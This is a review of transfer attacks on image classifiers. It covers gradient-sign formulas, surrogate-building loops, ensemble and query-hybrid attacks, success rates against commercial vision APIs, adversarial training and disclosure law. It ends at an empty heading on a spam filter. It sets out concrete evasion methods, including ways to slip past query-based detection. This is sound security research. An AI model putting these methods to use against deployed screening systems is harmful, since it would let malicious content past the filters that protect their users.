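# Testing deployed AI systems with transferable attacks: methods, disclosure and law

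## How an attack built on one model can work on another

Companies that run machine-learning systems rarely let outsiders see the model inside. They keep its parameters (the numbers fixed by training) on their own servers or locked in their hardware, so outsiders can only submit inputs and see the outputs. In a transfer attack, the tester gets around this by building a misleading input on a different model, which they control, and then trying the same input on the real system. This works surprisingly often, though much less often than scores against undefended models would suggest.

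Security researchers use transfer attacks to learn how deployed systems fail before malicious attackers do. The main technical question is whether an attack that works in the laboratory also works on the deployed system. There are also legal questions about whether testers may try the attack at all and whom they should tell.

### What an outsider can do

A tester with no special access can use the product as any customer would, record its outputs, and work offline on a separate model. The product under test is the *target*, and the separate model is the *surrogate*. The surrogate may be a free download or a model the tester trained, sometimes on the target's own answers. An attack *transfers* when an input built on the surrogate succeeds on the target. A transfer attack needs *white-box* access to the surrogate, which includes its parameters and gradients, but only *black-box* access to the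 target, which is limited to inputs and outputs.

A tester can also attack a black box by querying it repeatedly, changing an image slightly each time and checking whether the target's confidence in the right answer falls. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, reviewed 164 black-box attacks and sorted them partly by whether the attacker can query the target before the final attempt, and partly by what the interface returns. An interface may return a confidence score for every possible label, only the top few scores, or a label with no score, which gives the attacker the least information. Attacks that query the target generally succeed more often than pure transfer attacks. But each query may cost money, run into a rate limit or arouse suspicion, and sometimes the attacker can't query the target. The sender of a malicious file, for example, may be unable to test it on the recipient's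 scanner beforehand. A pure transfer attack is prepared offline, without feedback from the target. Many attacks combine the two methods, for instance by taking an input that already misleads the surrogate and refining it with a few queries to the target.

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that a model errs on it. The *perturbation budget* is the largest change the tester allows, which for images is usually a limit per pixel. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of transferable attacks, uses the customary limit of 16/255, which means that no pixel value may change by more than 16 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) uses a stricter limit of 4/255. An *untargeted* attack succeeds if the model makes any error, such as labelling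 a photograph of a dog as anything else. A *targeted* attack succeeds only if the model makes the error the attacker chose, such as labelling the dog as an aeroplane. A targeted attack can never be easier than an untargeted one, because labelling the dog as an aeroplane would also count as a success for the untargeted attack.

The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that meet a stated criterion, which varies between papers. Wang and colleagues count every altered image that the target labels wrongly, whereas Djilani and colleagues count only those on which the alteration changed the target's answer. The two rules give the same rate only if the target makes no mistakes on unaltered images. The first rule also counts images that the target would have got wrong anyway, which seems to affect Wang and colleagues' results. Against one model hardened by adversarial training (its makers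 trained it on adversarial examples), most attacks, weak and strong alike, score between 39% and 44%. These scores seem to reflect the model's error rate on unaltered images more than the effect of the attacks.

### One step along the gradient

To train a classifier, a developer defines a loss, L, a number that is large when the model's answer is badly wrong, and adjusts the parameters to bring it down. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the input to push the loss up. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇L, lists how fast the loss rises as each input value rises. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-line recipe, the fast gradient sign method:

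x' = x + ε·sign(∇L)

Here x is the original input, x' the altered one and ε the budget. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient, so every input value moves by exactly ε in whichever direction raises the loss. If the loss is linear in the input, this is the most damaging change the budget permits. For a neural network it is an approximation, and often quite a good one.

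A toy example with four input values shows how the step carries over to another model. Each model multiplies the inputs by its weights and adds up the results, and a positive score means class A. The input x = (0.5, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1) belongs to class A. Its loss rises as the score falls, so adding ε·sign(∇L) is the same as subtracting ε·sign(weights). The surrogate's weights are (3, −2, 1, −1), whose signs are (+, −, +, −). With ε = 0.25, the altered input is (0.25, 0.35, −0.05, 0.35). (A real image would not allow the negative value, but these inputs are plain numbers, not pixels.) The tester gives this input to two targets, P and Q, without having seen their weights.

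| Model | Weights | Score before | Score after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | (3, −2, 1, −1) | 1.4 | −0.35 | 1.75 |
| Target P | (2, −3, −1, −1) | 0.4 | −0.85 | 1.25 |
| Target Q | (1, 3, 2, −2) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The attack transfers to P and fails on Q. P's weights have the same sign as the surrogate's on every input except the third, so three of the four changes push P's score down and one small change pushes it up. Q's weights also differ in sign from the surrogate's on only one input, the second, but that input has Q's largest weight. The attack raises the second input because the surrogate's weight there is −2. Q's weight there is +3, so the same change raises Q's score by 0.75 and cancels more than half of the reduction from the other three changes.

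Transfer therefore depends on how closely the two models' gradients point in the same direction. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The cosine is 0.8 between the surrogate and P, and about 0.06 between the surrogate and Q.

Whether the attack transfers depends on the target's starting score as well as on alignment. If Q had started at 0.4, as P did, a fall of 0.5 would have flipped it. The failed transfer shows only that this surrogate was a poor guide to Q. Q is not robust, since an attacker who knew its weights could use the same budget to lower its score from 1.0 to −1.0.

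The toy example needs a budget as large as 0.25 because it has only four inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues note that with n inputs and weights of average size m, the score moves by ε·m·n, so many tiny changes add up to a large one. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. Random noise of the same size does little because its effects on the score mostly cancel, whereas following the gradient signs makes every change move the score in the same direction. In telling handwritten 3s from 7s, the sign step with ε = 0.25 raised a simple linear classifier's error from 1.6% to 99%.

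Deep networks are not linear, so an attacker may take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each. This can make the attack stronger on the surrogate but less likely to transfer. In a benchmark, Wang and colleagues built untargeted examples from 1,000 images on ResNet-50, a widely used image network, and tried them on other networks. A single sign step succeeded on 49.2% of images against ResNet-50 itself, 54.6% against VGG-16, which has a broadly similar design, and 11.9% against ViT, which has a quite different one. Ten smaller steps raised the success rate on ResNet-50 to 99.6% but lowered it to 36.5% on VGG-16 and 7.5% on ViT, because the repeated steps fitted the examples to quirks of ResNet-50 that the other networks lack.

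Much of the research since then has looked for ways to stop this overfitting. Attackers average gradients over steps, vary the image between steps or attack several surrogates at once. The simplest method, which carries momentum from one step to the next, raised the success rates to 57.9% on VGG-16 and 14.5% on ViT. GRA, a more elaborate method in the same table, reached 84.6% and 46.3%, although on the surrogate itself it did slightly worse than the plain ten-step attack. Near-perfect success on a surrogate is therefore poor evidence of how well an attack will work on a target.

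### Why models share their mistakes

None of this explains why two models trained by different people, perhaps on different data, should have aligned gradients. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the alignment to the models' near-linear behaviour. The best-known later explanation is that it comes largely from the data.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function that turns an input into a number. With the label y equal to +1 or −1, a feature f is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, meaning that it helps predict the label. It is robust if it stays useful after an attacker has made the worst change they are allowed to make. Some useful features are not robust. They are faint pixel patterns that do correlate with "cat" or "dog" across the dataset, but people do not notice them and a tiny change can reverse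 them. Ordinary training rewards whatever predicts the label, so a classifier learns these patterns along with ears and tails. Two models trained on similar data tend to learn similar patterns, and an attack that reverses them in one model also reverses them in the other.

The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" altered each training image slightly so that a standard model gave it a particular wrong label, then relabelled the image with that wrong label. To a person, the resulting dataset looks mislabelled, with dogs labelled "cat", for example. A new model was trained on this dataset and tested on ordinary, correctly labelled images. In the version where each true class always received the same wrong label, the new model scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes where guessing would score 10%, and 64.4% on a restricted version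 of the larger ImageNet collection. Normal training gives 95.3% and 96.6%. The visible content of the training images pointed to the wrong answer throughout, so anything useful the model learned came from the small alterations.

They also linked this directly to transfer by training five network designs on such a dataset, made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples transferred more often to the designs that learned more from the dataset.

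Shared features do not explain every adversarial example. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) searched for changes that mislead one model while ten others, trained for the same task, still give the right answer. The resulting examples misled the original model 98.6% of the time and a newly trained one 0.8% of the time, compared with 99.6% and 52.1% for the standard method. A model can therefore have errors that are entirely its own. Ilyas et al., who proposed the shared-features theory, accepted this in their reply and argued that it supports the theory, which predicts that examples avoiding the shared features will not transfer. That seems right, but the theory gives no way to tell in advance which examples will fail to transfer. Even with the standard method, on networks with identical designs and training data, nearly half of the targeted examples failed.

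Smaller disputes concern the features themselves. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) examined a variant of the experiment with randomly chosen wrong labels and found that faint traces of robust, visible features could explain at least 23.5 of the roughly 88 points of accuracy. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that they had designed the fixed-label version to rule this out. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that the unnoticed patterns are entangled with the visible ones, and so are less strange than the speckled look of a typical adversarial perturbation suggests.

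Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, take the gradients as they find them and ask how much damage an attack will do. For small changes, the rise in the target's loss is roughly the alteration multiplied, input by input, by the target's gradient. If the budget limits the overall length of the alteration, rather than the change to each input, the best attack on the surrogate moves the input a distance ε straight along the surrogate's gradient. The rise in the target's loss is then

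ε × (size of the target's gradient) × (cosine of the angle between the two gradients)

An attacker with white-box access to the target would get a cosine of 1, so the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the target's is the share of the possible damage that survives the transfer. The size of the target's gradient doesn't depend on the surrogate. A target whose loss changes steeply with its input is therefore easy to attack using any well-aligned surrogate.

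Demontis and colleagues add another factor, the stability of the surrogate. If retraining the surrogate on a fresh sample of similar data would change its loss a great deal, an attack tuned to one version is likely to fail on the target. Complex models, roughly those that can fit their training data more flexibly, tend to have steeper and less stable losses. So among models of the same type, complex ones are more vulnerable targets and simple ones are better surrogates.

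They tested this on handwritten digits, training surrogates and targets on separate images without querying the targets. Attacks built on simpler surrogates did transfer better on average, and the cosine correlated with their success. Surrogates trained on a fifth of the data did about as well as the rest, which suggests that keeping training data secret may not protect a product.

Calculating the cosine requires the target's gradient, which the tester lacks. Complexity can be compared only within one learning algorithm, so the gradient sizes of two different types of model can't be used to judge which is weaker. The formula also doesn't explain why alignment occurs. Shared features are one plausible reason, so the two accounts are more compatible than their separate literatures might suggest.

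In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) consider two networks that give the same output for every input but encode the input differently. Any change to the input must affect both networks equally, but a change made directly to one network's internal encoding may not transfer to the other. If the second network's encoding is a random rotation of the first, the same change is as likely to help the attack as to hinder it, and with 1,000 internal dimensions its typical effect is about 2.5% of the original. Their tests on image classifiers showed the same pattern. The proof for input changes assumes that the networks agree on every input, including altered ones, which is close to assuming the conclusion, and real networks agree mostly on ordinary inputs. Still, it explains why similar behaviour can be enough for an attack to transfer when the networks' internals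 differ.

Djilani and colleagues list ten explanations of transfer, including shared features and gradient similarity, and find that researchers had mostly tested them in undemanding ways, with large budgets, simple attacks or undefended targets. LGV, one of the strongest transfer attacks, succeeded 87.39% of the time against a standard model but 2.17% against a 2020 defence that relies on adversarial training. Surrogates that had also gone through adversarial training did better against hardened targets, by 6.49 percentage points on average. That fits the shared-features account, since a hardened model should rely on different features from an ordinary one. A tester who doesn't know how the vendor trained the target may therefore have picked the wrong surrogate.

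### When a model's error is a product's vulnerability

A successful transfer shows that a model makes an error on a certain input, which is easy to confuse with showing that a product is vulnerable. A product is vulnerable if someone can use such an error, through the channels open to them, to make the whole system do something that matters.

A product may resize, crop or compress an image before the model receives it, and any of these can erase an attacker's alteration of a few brightness steps per pixel. Djilani and colleagues cite a finding that preprocessing made attacks seven times less effective when the attacker had not anticipated it. The same work found that attackers who did anticipate it got past it easily.

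The altered input must also still do its job, so a disguised malicious program must still run. In a test on Android malware, Demontis and colleagues therefore added at most 30 features to each program and removed none. They set the detectors to raise a false alarm on 0.5% of legitimate apps, since a detector that flags everything is impossible to evade but useless. These limits changed some of the results. Random forests, which decide by the vote of many small decision trees, had been easy to mislead on handwritten digits, where the attack could slightly alter almost every pixel. They held up much better when it could change only a few features.

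Even if an input fools the model, a second filter, another sensor or a person who reviews doubtful cases may catch it. If a photo service labels one doctored picture of a dog as an aeroplane, the mistake harms nobody. But if the service screens uploads for illegal material and acts on the label automatically, the same kind of mistake can let that material through. To show that a product is vulnerable, a tester has to send the input by the route a real attacker would use and record how the complete system responds, including when the attack fails.

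A product can also be more vulnerable than any test limited to small changes reveals, because a real attacker doesn't have to stay within 16/255. If no person will ever see the picture, the attacker can make it look as odd as they like. Engstrom and colleagues agree that small, bounded changes are a very small part of what models ought to withstand.

A tester who finds a vulnerability can use *coordinated disclosure*, which means telling the vendor first and publishing after a fix or an agreed period. If the attack is transferable, the tester may need to tell several vendors, since an input that works on one product may well work on its competitors. *Good-faith research* is testing done to find and help correct flaws, and designed to avoid harm. American law adds its own conditions to the term. A *safe harbor* is a promise or a legal rule that protects such research from liability or sanctions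 if it meets set conditions. If a company makes the promise, it binds the company but not prosecutors.

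## Commercial image-recognition services, 2016 to 2024

Several large companies sell image recognition by the request. A customer sends a picture through an API (the interface that lets one program use another) and gets back a list of labels. This made the services convenient early targets for transfer attacks. Published success rates against them range from about 6% to more than 96%, and most of that spread seems to come from differences in what the researchers attacked and what they counted as a success. These tests all date from before 2025, and vendors replace their models, so the figures are not a guide to how the services would perform today.

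### Copying a model through its answers

An attacker who wants a surrogate that resembles the target usually lacks the target's training data. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, got around this by using the target to label the data for them. Their attacker needs only the label that the target gives each input, without any scores. The procedure is a loop:

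1. Collect a small seed set, such as ten images of each handwritten digit.
2. Send the images to the target and record its labels.
3. Train the surrogate on the labelled images.
4. Make a new image from each existing one by shifting it in a direction to which the surrogate is sensitive.
5. Add the new images to the set and return to step 2.

Step 4 uses the surrogate's Jacobian, a table of how fast each of its outputs changes as each input value changes. If the target labelled an image "3", the attacker takes the row of the table for "3" and keeps only the signs:

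x_new = x + λ·sign(∂F₃/∂x)

Here F₃ is the surrogate's output for "3" and λ is the step size, which was 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The arithmetic resembles the fast gradient sign method, but this step is meant to make the surrogate classify the image more strongly as a 3. If the target gives the new image another label, the next round of training moves the surrogate towards the target. Papernot and colleagues also tried picking new points with random noise, but the surrogates trained on those points failed to learn.

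The set doubles each round, so 100 seed images become 800 after three rounds and 6,400 after six. To limit queries, the attacker can stop doubling after a few rounds and extend only a random selection of images. In one example, this cut the queries for ten rounds from 102,400 to 3,600. In a local test, reversing the sign of λ every few rounds raised the share of images on which surrogate and target agreed from 78.01% to 89.28%.

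For the main experiment, Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset to MetaMind, a company that trained neural networks for its customers. After 36 hours the service returned a network with 94.97% accuracy. Six rounds of the loop, starting from 150 other MNIST images, produced a surrogate with 81.20% accuracy. The researchers then altered 10,000 test images with a single sign step on the surrogate, and MetaMind's network mislabelled 84.24% of them. A second surrogate started from 100 digits that the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad. It reached only 67.00% accuracy, but MetaMind's network still mislabelled 78.72% of its adversarial examples, which suggests that a surrogate can classify poorly and still produce attacks that transfer.

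They repeated the test on models hosted by Amazon and Google, using either a neural network or logistic regression (a simple model that weights and adds up the inputs) as the surrogate. The share of altered images that each target mislabelled was:

| Queries used to train the surrogate | Amazon, neural network | Amazon, logistic regression | Google, neural network | Google, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
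| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with both refinements | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

Amazon's documentation indicated that its model was itself a logistic regression, which probably explains why the simple surrogate did so well against it with only 800 queries. All these attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale, or about 76/255, nearly five times the usual limit for photographs today. Handwritten digits stay legible after such a change because they are almost pure black and white.

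Papernot and colleagues created all three targets themselves, by uploading MNIST and letting each platform train a model on it. The targets were private digit classifiers that ran on the companies' machines, although *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes them as "real world image recognition systems from Amazon, Google, and MetaMind". The researchers could not see which algorithm each platform had chosen or how it had set it up. But they knew the task, the ten possible labels and the exact training data, and they took most of their seeds from the same collection. The models were also not part of a product with filters or human reviewers that an attacker would have to get past. The experiment shows that outsiders can use modest resources to approximate a classifier they can't inspect, but it is weak evidence about the recognition services that Google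 and Amazon sold to the public.

The same arrangement made permission simple, because the researchers attacked models in their own accounts, where a successful attack could not harm other customers. They told all three companies anyway, but their disclosure statement doesn't mention any reply. Even for a customer's own account, a provider's terms may forbid training a model on the service's outputs.

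### Choosing the wrong label

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, attacked Clarifai's commercial image-labelling service, which used a model Clarifai had trained itself. The researchers didn't know the model's training data, type or full list of labels, and they didn't query it to build their surrogates. They prepared the attack entirely on five public networks, using 100 photographs that all five labelled correctly.

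In their local tests, untargeted attacks transferred far better than targeted ones. When they built untargeted examples on one network, the other four labeled only 5% to 39% of the images correctly. For the targeted attack, they chose a wrong label for each photograph that was far in meaning from the true one. The network used to build the examples gave the chosen label every time, but the other networks did so for at most 4% of images.

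One way to see why is to picture the space of all possible images as a map with a region for each label. An untargeted attack only has to leave the region of the correct label. Liu and colleagues plotted a slice of this map for one photograph and found that the border of the correct region lay in much the same place for all five networks, so an attack that crosses it in one network will often cross it in another. A targeted attack has to reach one particular region out of 1,000, and the regions farther from the original image differed between networks. No network had more than 21 labels on the slice, so a direction that leads to the chosen label in one surrogate may never reach it in another network.

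They also found that the gradients of different networks were almost perpendicular, with cosines close to 0. Transfer may still depend on aligned gradients. With 150,528 input values, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.003, so a cosine of 0.03 would look like zero in a table but be ten times what chance produces. The formula that links damage to the cosine also holds only for small changes to the image, and these changes were large.

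To make targeted attacks transfer, Liu and colleagues attacked several surrogates at once. Suppose there are k surrogates and p₁ to p_k are the probabilities they give the chosen label for the altered image x'. The attacker looks for the x' that minimises

−log(α₁p₁ + α₂p₂ + … + α_k·p_k) + λ·d(x, x')

The weights α add up to 1, d measures the distance between x' and the original x, and λ sets how much that distance counts. (This λ is not the step size above.) Liu and colleagues used equal weights and set λ to 0, so the optimiser's settings determined the size of the change. The logarithm approaches zero only if the average probability approaches 1, so the attack has to find a change that works on most of the surrogates. A change that exploits a quirk of one network raises only one term of the average.

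An adversarial image doesn't have to work on every surrogate. If three of four surrogates give the chosen label a probability of 0.9 and the last gives it 0.1, the average probability is still 0.7. In the experiments, individual surrogates gave the chosen label to between 63% and 99% of images.

Liu and colleagues built each ensemble from four networks and tested it on a fifth. The fifth network gave the attacker's chosen label to 38% to 46% of images when it was a ResNet, 24% when it was VGG-16 and 11% when it was GoogLeNet. These rates were well above the 4% for single surrogates, but each ResNet had two close relatives in the ensemble, while VGG-16 and GoogLeNet had none. The GoogLeNet figure is probably the better guide to an unfamiliar commercial model. The ensemble attacks also changed the images more, by about 30 brightness steps out of 255 on average (root mean square), compared with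 about 23 for single surrogates. Both exceed a limit of 16/255. Larger changes had not helped the single-surrogate attack, so the extra size is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) later recommended that attackers who cannot probe the target use an ensemble of models. It noted that transfer rates could range from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the models and data.

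Most of the untargeted examples succeeded on Clarifai. Of the 100 targeted examples built on VGG-16 alone, 57 received labels unrelated to the true label, but only two received labels close to the target label. For examples built on the ensemble, those numbers rose to 76 and 18. For a picture of rose hips altered to be labeled as a stupa, a kind of Buddhist monument, Clarifai returned "Buddha", "gold" and "temple".

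Clarifai used different labels from the surrogate models, so someone had to judge whether a label such as "temple" was close enough to "stupa" to count as a match. Liu and colleagues call their measure subjective and do not describe any blind judging. A judge who knows the intended label will probably find near matches more easily, which matters because the result rests on only 18 images. In describing the test, they do not mention any contact with Clarifai.

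### Thousands of images and four live services

Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, replaced the subjective judgement with a written rule and ran a much larger test. They altered each of 200 photographs under 180 combinations of surrogate, training method and attack, and sent the resulting 36,000 adversarial examples to Google Cloud Vision, Amazon's AWS Rekognition, Baidu Cloud and Aliyun (Alibaba's cloud service). They used a second set of 36,000 to test whether the services could tell men from women in photographs, except at Google, which did not offer the function.

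Deciding what counted as an error was difficult because a service may return several correct labels for one picture, such as "sports", "sphere" and "baseball" for a baseball, each with its own confidence. Mao and colleagues went through each service's answers to the unaltered pictures and listed by hand the labels that fitted each class. They ignored labels below a confidence of 50% at Google and Amazon and 10% at Baidu and Aliyun, which tended to give lower scores. An altered picture counted as *misclassified* if no acceptable label remained, and as *matched* if the service returned a label that fitted the surrogate's wrong answer. A picture can be matched without being misclassified, because a service may list the right and the wrong label together.

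The table shows the average results for attacks built on ResNet surrogates. Its last column comes from a separate test with random noise.

| Service | Misclassified | Matched | Misclassified with random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 23.2% | 10.0% | 39.1% |
| Baidu Cloud | 19.3% | 2.9% | 36.7% |
| AWS Rekognition | 7.1% | 3.8% | 16.5% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 9.7% | 25.4% |

Mao and colleagues warn against ranking the services by these numbers, because the results depend on ten classes, hand-made label lists and different confidence thresholds. The order also changes with the measure. Aliyun did best on misclassification and almost worst on matching, while Baidu did the reverse. The misclassification rate also includes pictures the service would have got wrong without the attack.

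The averages are for an attacker who picks a method at random. Mao and colleagues report that choosing the fast gradient sign method raised misclassification by 7.3 percentage points and matching by 2.1. Service and attack method accounted for most of the variation in misclassification, and the details of how they trained the surrogate accounted for very little. This helps testers, who can easily change the attack but can only guess at the right surrogate.

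Some laboratory findings also held on the live services. One-step attacks transferred better than their many-step versions, as they did from ResNet-50 to other networks in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues. Demontis and colleagues had found that simpler surrogates worked better, but on the live services ResNets of 18, 34 and 50 layers worked equally well as surrogates for object recognition, and among four VGG networks the 16-layer version beat both shallower and deeper ones. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Demontis and colleagues defined complexity by how much the loss varies, while the study of live services defined it by the number of layers. Surrogates pretrained on a large dataset produced slightly fewer misclassifications but slightly more matches, so it is hard to say whether they were more or less similar to the targets.

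Mao and colleagues seem to overstate their case when they present their matching rates as evidence against Liu and colleagues' finding that targeted attacks almost never transfer. Liu and colleagues chose in advance, from 1,000 possibilities, a label very different from the correct one. Mao and colleagues mostly accepted whichever error was easiest to produce on the surrogate, out of ten classes, and then checked whether the service made a similar one. Two of their nine methods optimised towards a chosen label, and those two had some of the lowest matching rates.

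Mao and colleagues also tested random noise, which uses no gradient. They raised or lowered every pixel value by 0.1 (about 25/255) at random, and tried again up to 1,000 times until the noise misled the surrogate. On every service, this noise beat the average attack by more than the fast gradient sign method's 7.3 points. The researchers conclude that the overall size of a change, summed over all pixels, matters more for transfer than the largest change to any one pixel. This would also explain why two sophisticated attacks that search for the smallest change did badly.

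The services may also have been bad at classifying noisy pictures. If so, part of what the study measured as transfer had little to do with mistakes the models share. The noise had passed a check against the surrogate, so it wasn't a clean control. A tester who wants to claim transfer should also send the same pictures with unselected noise of equal size and report the difference. Liu and colleagues ran this comparison on their local networks, where plain noise was far less effective than gradient attacks.

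### Combining surrogates with queries

A tester who can query the target can make repeated attempts. Suya and colleagues use the term "hybrid attacks" for attacks that combine surrogates with queries. A surrogate can supply an input for queries to refine, and it can also narrow the search. The tester can also use queries to improve the surrogate, as in Papernot and colleagues' loop.

In *Transferability of White-box Perturbations*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2024) built the Dispersed Sampling Attack for commercial services. It leaves its surrogates unchanged and queries the target to find out which of many attempts transfers. The tester needs only the target's top label. In each round, the tester adds a little random noise to the original picture, sets a random limit on the size of the perturbation, picks one surrogate and runs an ordinary white-box attack on it. The noise and the varying limit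 make each attempt different. The tester then sends the result to the target. If it succeeds, the tester keeps it, requires later successes to have smaller perturbations and makes that surrogate more likely to be picked again.

A surrogate's chance of selection is proportional to its number of past successes plus 10, so four surrogates start at 25% each. If one collects ten successes before the others have any, its chance rises to 20 in 50, or 40%. Successes carry over from one picture to the next, so the tester gradually learns which public network best resembles the service. After 100 rounds per surrogate, if the best result is still too large, a conventional query-based attack shrinks it further.

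Liu and colleagues' ensemble looks for a change that misleads every surrogate, which makes sense when an attacker has only one attempt. This method can query the target, so it can try a change that misleads just one surrogate, because a wrong guess uses only one request. In a local test on photographs, a single transfer attempt succeeded 76.6% of the time. The full method succeeded 99.1% of the time with an average of 91 queries, compared with 78.0% and 2,059 queries for the conventional query-based attack alone.

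Shen and colleagues then attacked the services of Amazon, Microsoft (Azure), Baidu and Tencent, using at most 1,000 queries per picture. They ran the test once with a limit on the overall change to each picture and once with the usual limit of 16/255 per pixel.

| Service | Success, overall limit | Average queries | Success, per-pixel limit | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 90% | 171.3 | 70% | 334.6 |
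| Azure | 90% | 133.0 | 90% | 132.8 |
| Baidu | 90% | 139.3 | 85% | 167.6 |
| Tencent | 100% | 29.6 | 90% | 108.1 |

The best of five rival hybrid attacks had success rates between 45% and 80%, depending on the service and the limit. The paper's summary of about 90% success with about 200 queries is fair for the overall limit but slightly overstates the results for the per-pixel limit.

Each percentage comes from only 20 pictures. Eighteen successes out of 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 68% to 99%, so the differences between services mean little. The advantage over the rival attacks is more convincing because it appears on all four services under both limits. The query averages count each failure as 1,000 queries, so the two failures on AWS under the overall limit account for more than half of the total there. The 18 successes averaged about 79 queries.

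Shen and colleagues give typical prices of $0.30 to $1.50 per thousand requests and rate limits of 120 to 1,800 requests per minute. Even at the highest price and the lowest rate limit, a 200-query attack costs 30 cents and takes less than two minutes.

A vendor could try to detect an attack from its series of similar queries. In one of the local tests, Blacklight, a defence that stores past queries and looks for near-duplicates, reduced the success rates of three of the five rival attacks to zero. It had no effect on the Dispersed Sampling Attack, which needed fewer than four queries on average in that test and sent pictures that differed more from each other. Shen and colleagues published their code, and the main text of their paper does not describe notifying the four vendors.

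### What the success rates leave out

Both live studies tested AWS. Mao and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 7.1%, and Shen and colleagues reported 90% two years later. The studies used different methods and success criteria, so the two rates do not show how much attacks improved. Mao and colleagues averaged over weak and strong methods, allowed one attempt per altered picture and required every acceptable label to disappear. Shen and colleagues used their best method, allowed up to 1,000 attempts and looked only at the main category the service returned.

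Suya and colleagues found the same kind of problem throughout the literature on black-box attacks. Researchers often compare a new attack with older ones that had fewer resources. For example, an attack that uses surrogates will naturally beat one that doesn't, but this is little evidence that it rests on a better idea. When Suya and colleagues gave surrogates to one of these weaker baselines, the newer attack's claim to outperform it no longer held. Shen and colleagues avoided this particular problem by giving all the hybrid attacks in their comparison the same surrogates.

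Another fault is that studies of transfer attacks usually give each method the same number of optimisation steps, although a step can take much longer in one method than in another. Real attackers care about how much they can achieve before a deadline. Suya and colleagues found that some attacks reached notably higher success rates when every attack had the same time instead of the same number of steps. Query counts also leave out work done on the tester's own computer, such as the complete white-box attack that each query in the Dispersed Sampling Attack requires.

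A tester could also raise or lower the success rate by choosing different pictures, without changing the attack. Mao and colleagues found that pictures the surrogate got wrong before any alteration made better adversarial examples than pictures it got right. Liu and colleagues used only photographs that all five of their networks recognised, which made the test cleaner and harder.

Researchers have also neglected the type of access that many commercial services give. These services commonly return a short list of labels with scores, but most studies assume an interface that returns either more or less than that. Suya and colleagues adapted an attack to the short list and got the best results known for that setting, but it still did worse than existing attacks that use only the top label. An attacker with a short list should do at least as well as those attacks, because they can ignore everything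 but the top label. The likely explanation is that few people have worked on this setting, so current results probably understate what an attacker could do with such a list.

### Training against the attack

Adversarial training is the standard attempt to fix the model itself. During training, the developer repeatedly attacks the current version of the model, adds the resulting images to the training data with their correct labels, and continues. In its usual modern form, the developer looks for parameters θ that minimise the average over the training data of

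max L(θ, x + δ, y), taken over all changes δ within the budget ε

Here x is the original image and y is its label. The developer minimises the loss on the worst permitted version of each image. That maximum loss is too hard to compute exactly, so the developer approximates it with an attack, and the protection depends on how good the attack is. Each round of training also takes longer, and the hardened model often loses some accuracy on ordinary images.

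Papernot and colleagues had already found that training a classifier against changes smaller than the attacker's could mislead the defender. They trained a local digit classifier against changes of 0.15 and attacked it with changes of 0.3. A single gradient-sign step succeeded 10.12% of the time when computed on the classifier itself, but 38.54% of the time when computed on a surrogate. Normally the first, white-box attack should do better. The training seems to have flattened the loss just around the training images, so the classifier's own gradient no longer pointed towards its errors. An undefended surrogate's gradient could still be used to find them. Papernot and colleagues call this *gradient masking*. When they trained against changes of 0.3, the surrogate attack at 0.3 fell to 1.31%, although changes of 0.4 still succeeded 10.30% of the time.

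Later versions of adversarial training have held up well against transfer attacks. Djilani and colleagues tried 13 black-box attacks, with a perturbation limit of 4/255, on ImageNet models from a public ranking of defences. Even simple adversarial training stopped most of them. Models trained to resist strong white-box attacks also resisted black-box ones, so a vendor can run the white-box test on its own model without imitating every possible outside attacker. Newer defences brought smaller and smaller gains in robustness, and within a family of defences, the size and design of the network made little difference.

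The small limit makes the attack harder, but it can't be the whole explanation. Shen and colleagues tested their attack on small images with a per-pixel limit of 16/255 and up to 4,000 queries. It succeeded every time against an undefended network, with an average of 4.5 queries, but 9.0% of the time against an adversarially trained one.

An attacker can respond by hardening the surrogate as well. When Shen and colleagues added one adversarially trained network to their surrogates, success against the defended target rose from 9.0% to 56.3%. Djilani and colleagues saw a smaller increase with BASES, a hybrid attack that uses queries to adjust the weights of an ensemble. Its success against the most robust models rose from 1.26% to 12.55% when it used a recent robust model as a surrogate. Researchers who publish a hardened model are therefore also publishing a better surrogate. Djilani and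 colleagues found that none of the developers of the 20 leading defences in the ranking had examined this risk.

Nobody outside the vendors knows whether the commercial services used adversarial training. The Dispersed Sampling Attack, using ordinary public networks as surrogates, succeeded against them on 70% to 90% of pictures under the per-pixel limit. That is much closer to its local results on undefended models than on hardened ones. The comparison is loose because the local test used smaller pictures and fewer classes, but it suggests that in about 2023 four large vendors were selling image recognition with little of the protection that adversarial training gives.

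## The Proofpoint spam filter, 2019

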